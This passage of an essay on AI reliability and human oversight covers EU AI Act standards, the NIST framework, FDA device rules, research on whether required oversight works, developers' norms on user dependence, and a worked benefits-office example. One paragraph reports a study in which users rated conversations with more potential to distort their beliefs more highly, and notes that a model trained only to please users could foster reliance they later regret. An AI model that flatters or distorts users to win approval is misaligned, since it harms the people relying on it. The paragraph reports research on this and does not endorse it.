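The draft on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, shows that the draft has clauses on how quickly overseers must react, what happens when they are overloaded, and testing for automation bias. Testing would go beyond the Act, which only requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias. DIN lists a draft on accuracy and robustness for January 2027, and in August it also opened separate projects on these topics. A provider can already follow an official standard for managing quality, but not one for measuring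 accuracy.

The amendment also weakened a rule that covers ordinary office chatbots. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who used AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help them learn. The Union says it relaxed the duty because the stricter version did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence and training.

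### The NIST framework and medical devices

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but many organisations use the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, transparency and fairness, and treats one of them, "valid and reliable", as the base for the others. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

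NIST treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness. The other characteristics it lists mostly concern what a system does to people and who is responsible for it, so a reliabilist could accept the whole list without believing that machines have motives. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to define and document human oversight, but it deliberately does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

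For decades, regulators of medical devices have had to decide how much risk is acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a device reasonably safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks for its intended uses and conditions of use. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. IDx-DR was the first such program to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

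Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, the setting where doctors would use it. Before the trial, they set targets of detecting the disease in at least 85% of the people who had it and clearing at least 82.5% of those who did not. The program achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. It gave a result for 96% of the patients it could have assessed and gave none for the rest because their images were not good enough.

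This trial set numerical thresholds in advance, tested the program where people would use it, and counted how often it gave no answer, all of which the AI Act leaves open. But most devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without such a trial.

Medical device rules also cover how people use a product. FDA guidance from 2016 suggests testing devices with at least 15 people from each main group of users. That is enough to find common design problems, but not to show that mistakes are rare. If all 15 used a device safely, as many as 18% of users could still make a serious mistake, by the same statistical standard as in the tests of AI systems.

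Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, even if nobody was harmed the first time. If an AI system missed a tumour, for example, the manufacturer might have to report it even if a doctor found the tumour in time. Near misses usually outnumber injuries, so regulators can learn much more from them than from injuries alone.

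In Europe, an AI medical device will come under both the AI Act and the existing device rules. The July amendment allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

### Whether required oversight works

Ben Green doubts that rules like Article 14 protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot do what any of these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, since an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has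 the final say. If the tool does harm, that official may get the blame.

Later evidence supports his first objection. In an experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system about as often as a fair one. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial also did worse with a biased model's advice.

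The Allegheny screeners did better, at least when scores were too low, probably because they had information besides the score. Green's claim is therefore too general. How well people oversee a system depends on what information they have that the system lacks, and on whether their employer lets them act on it.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) try to say what overseers need. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they propose four conditions:

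- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- **Knowledge:** she has access to the relevant facts about the system and the situation.
- **Self-control:** she can act on her own judgment, and is not too tired or distracted to do so.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what the role is for.

An Allegheny screener who needs a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case has limited causal power. A screener who has never learned how the tool works lacks some of the knowledge needed for oversight. One who agrees with a score to keep her override rate down has the wrong intentions, though they may come from her managers. The AI Act covers power and knowledge in some detail, self-control less, and intentions hardly at all.

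The fourth condition adds a moral judgement of the overseer to the standard. A benefits officer who wants to refuse as many claims as possible would oversee even a very accurate system badly, because she would correct only the errors that favour applicants.

An overseer could meet all four conditions and still miss 40% of a system's errors, because some errors leave no sign she could notice. Only measurement can show how many she catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that such measurement will be hard to build into law, because it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that an override button exists and that staff attended a course, but neither fact shows that the staff catch errors.

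Airports test their baggage screeners more directly. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screeners notice. A hospital or public office could test its overseers in the same way, by planting wrong recommendations among the AI system's real ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the results would probably overstate how well the overseers catch errors, but they would still be better evidence than a training certificate.

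Green would move the burden from the individual official to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review and approve that justification. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep human overseers but design the institution around their fallibility. He borrows from how democracies treat officials, with limited terms, shared decisions, and a duty to give reasons that others can challenge.

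These proposals complement each other more than they compete. Reviewing tools before adoption can screen out bad ones, but officials are still needed to notice when a particular family's record is wrong, and they cannot make a bad tool good. Green's second objection also partly supports his own remedy, because an agency that had to show how many errors its staff catch could not use their presence as an excuse.

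### Developers' norms on dependence

Nobody oversees most everyday reliance on chatbots. The AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to someone at home who asks a chatbot about her lease, and much therefore depends on how the developer has trained the chatbot to respond.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that it is fine for people to rely on the model in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve her programming, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it. The document also compares AI with a good doctor or an encyclopaedia. Depending on such a source is appropriate, it says, if the source is reliable and people's trust is sensitive to that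 reliability, which is nearly the definition of calibrated reliance.

OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does. It ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

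Anthropic's test works well for the loss of skills, because whether a loss matters depends largely on what a person wants to be able to do. It also separates what people would endorse from what they like at the time. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A developer that trained its models only to please users could therefore encourage reliance that those users would later regret.

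But people can endorse their reliance sensibly only if they know how often the system is wrong. A tenant who has never checked the chatbot's answers may approve of relying on it because she has never caught a mistake. The test also counts only the user's endorsement. A call screener might endorse relying on a risk score that sends investigators to the wrong families, without anyone having consulted those families.

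### What a reliability standard would require

A full reliability standard would combine existing legal requirements with those that the tests and experiments suggest are missing from the law. Suppose a city's benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year for help with rent and uses a system that recommends granting or refusing each one. The AI Act would treat this system as high-risk, so the Act's duties for such systems would apply from December 2027. The amounts in the table are invented.

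| Requirement | In the benefits office | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A named task and conditions | Judge whether tenants with regular wages qualify; exclude the self-employed | Required |
| Stated error costs | £10,000 for a wrongful refusal, £2,000 for a wrongful grant | Left open |
| Evidence from representative cases | Test on a random sample of the office's own recent applications | Partly required: the provider must use representative data, but need not test at this office |
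| Confidence for each output | Show the chance that each recommendation is right, and check that the figures are calibrated | Left open |
| Thresholds for accepting, checking or declining | Set them from the error costs | Left open |
| Overseers who can catch errors | Give caseworkers an hour per review and the power to overrule, and measure the errors they catch | Partly required: competence, training, authority and support, but no set time or measurement |
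| Monitoring for drift | Re-examine 100 unchecked grants every month | Required, but the method is left open |
| Incident reports | Record every wrongful refusal and its cause | Partly required: serious incidents and risks |
| Independent audit | Have an outsider repeat the tests every year | Left open: the provider can assess this kind of system itself |

The office could test the system by asking experienced caseworkers to decide a sample of applications again from the full file, without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. It should not use its own past decisions as the standard, because those may contain the same mistakes as the system's recommendations. The caseworkers' decisions would be an imperfect standard, but they would reflect applicants' eligibility rather than the office's habits.

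Setting the error costs is a value judgment, which the council should make in public. A family wrongly refused help may lose its home, while a wrongful grant mainly costs the city money. If a review takes £40 of a caseworker's time and catches 80% of errors, the checking rule with these error costs says that the office should accept a refusal unchecked only when it is more than 99.5% likely to be right, and a grant only when it is more than 97.5% likely to be right.

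The office would need about 600 tested refusals with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the system's most confident refusals meet that threshold. Until then, a caseworker should review every refusal. European data-protection law also restricts fully automated decisions, so the office might have to do this anyway. If an application falls outside the tested conditions, the system should give no recommendation, and a caseworker should decide it from the start.

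Suppose this means reviewing 2,000 refusals and 2,000 doubtful grants a year. At an hour each, the reviews would take about two and a half full-time caseworkers. If the office pays for only one, each review gets 24 minutes. The office would still have a human overseer with the authority to overrule the system, but she might no longer catch 80% of the errors.

To find out, the office could plant 200 wrong recommendations, using old applications with the names changed so that no real family is affected. It should mix in correct ones too, or a caseworker could do well by rejecting every recommendation. Suppose the caseworkers catch 120 of the 200 errors, or 60%. If 100 of the year's 2,000 recommended refusals are wrong, they will refuse 40 eligible families, twice as many as the office had assumed.

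The monthly sample would show whether errors in unchecked grants are becoming more common. If 1% of these grants are normally wrong, the office could investigate whenever it finds four or more errors in a sample of 100, which would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the office would have about a 74% chance of noticing in any given month. When the eligibility rules change, the office should retest the system before using it.

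Appeals are a useful source of incident reports but a poor measure of the number of errors. If only a quarter of the 40 wrongly refused families appealed, the office would hear about 10 of them. The families who did not appeal might be the least able to, for instance because they speak the language poorly. The office should therefore also re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

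An auditor should choose that sample, since an office that picks its own cases can avoid the difficult ones. The auditor should also be able to question the £10,000 and £2,000 figures. An office under pressure to save money could lower the first figure until far fewer refusals seemed worth reviewing, and the system would pass every test based on the new thresholds.
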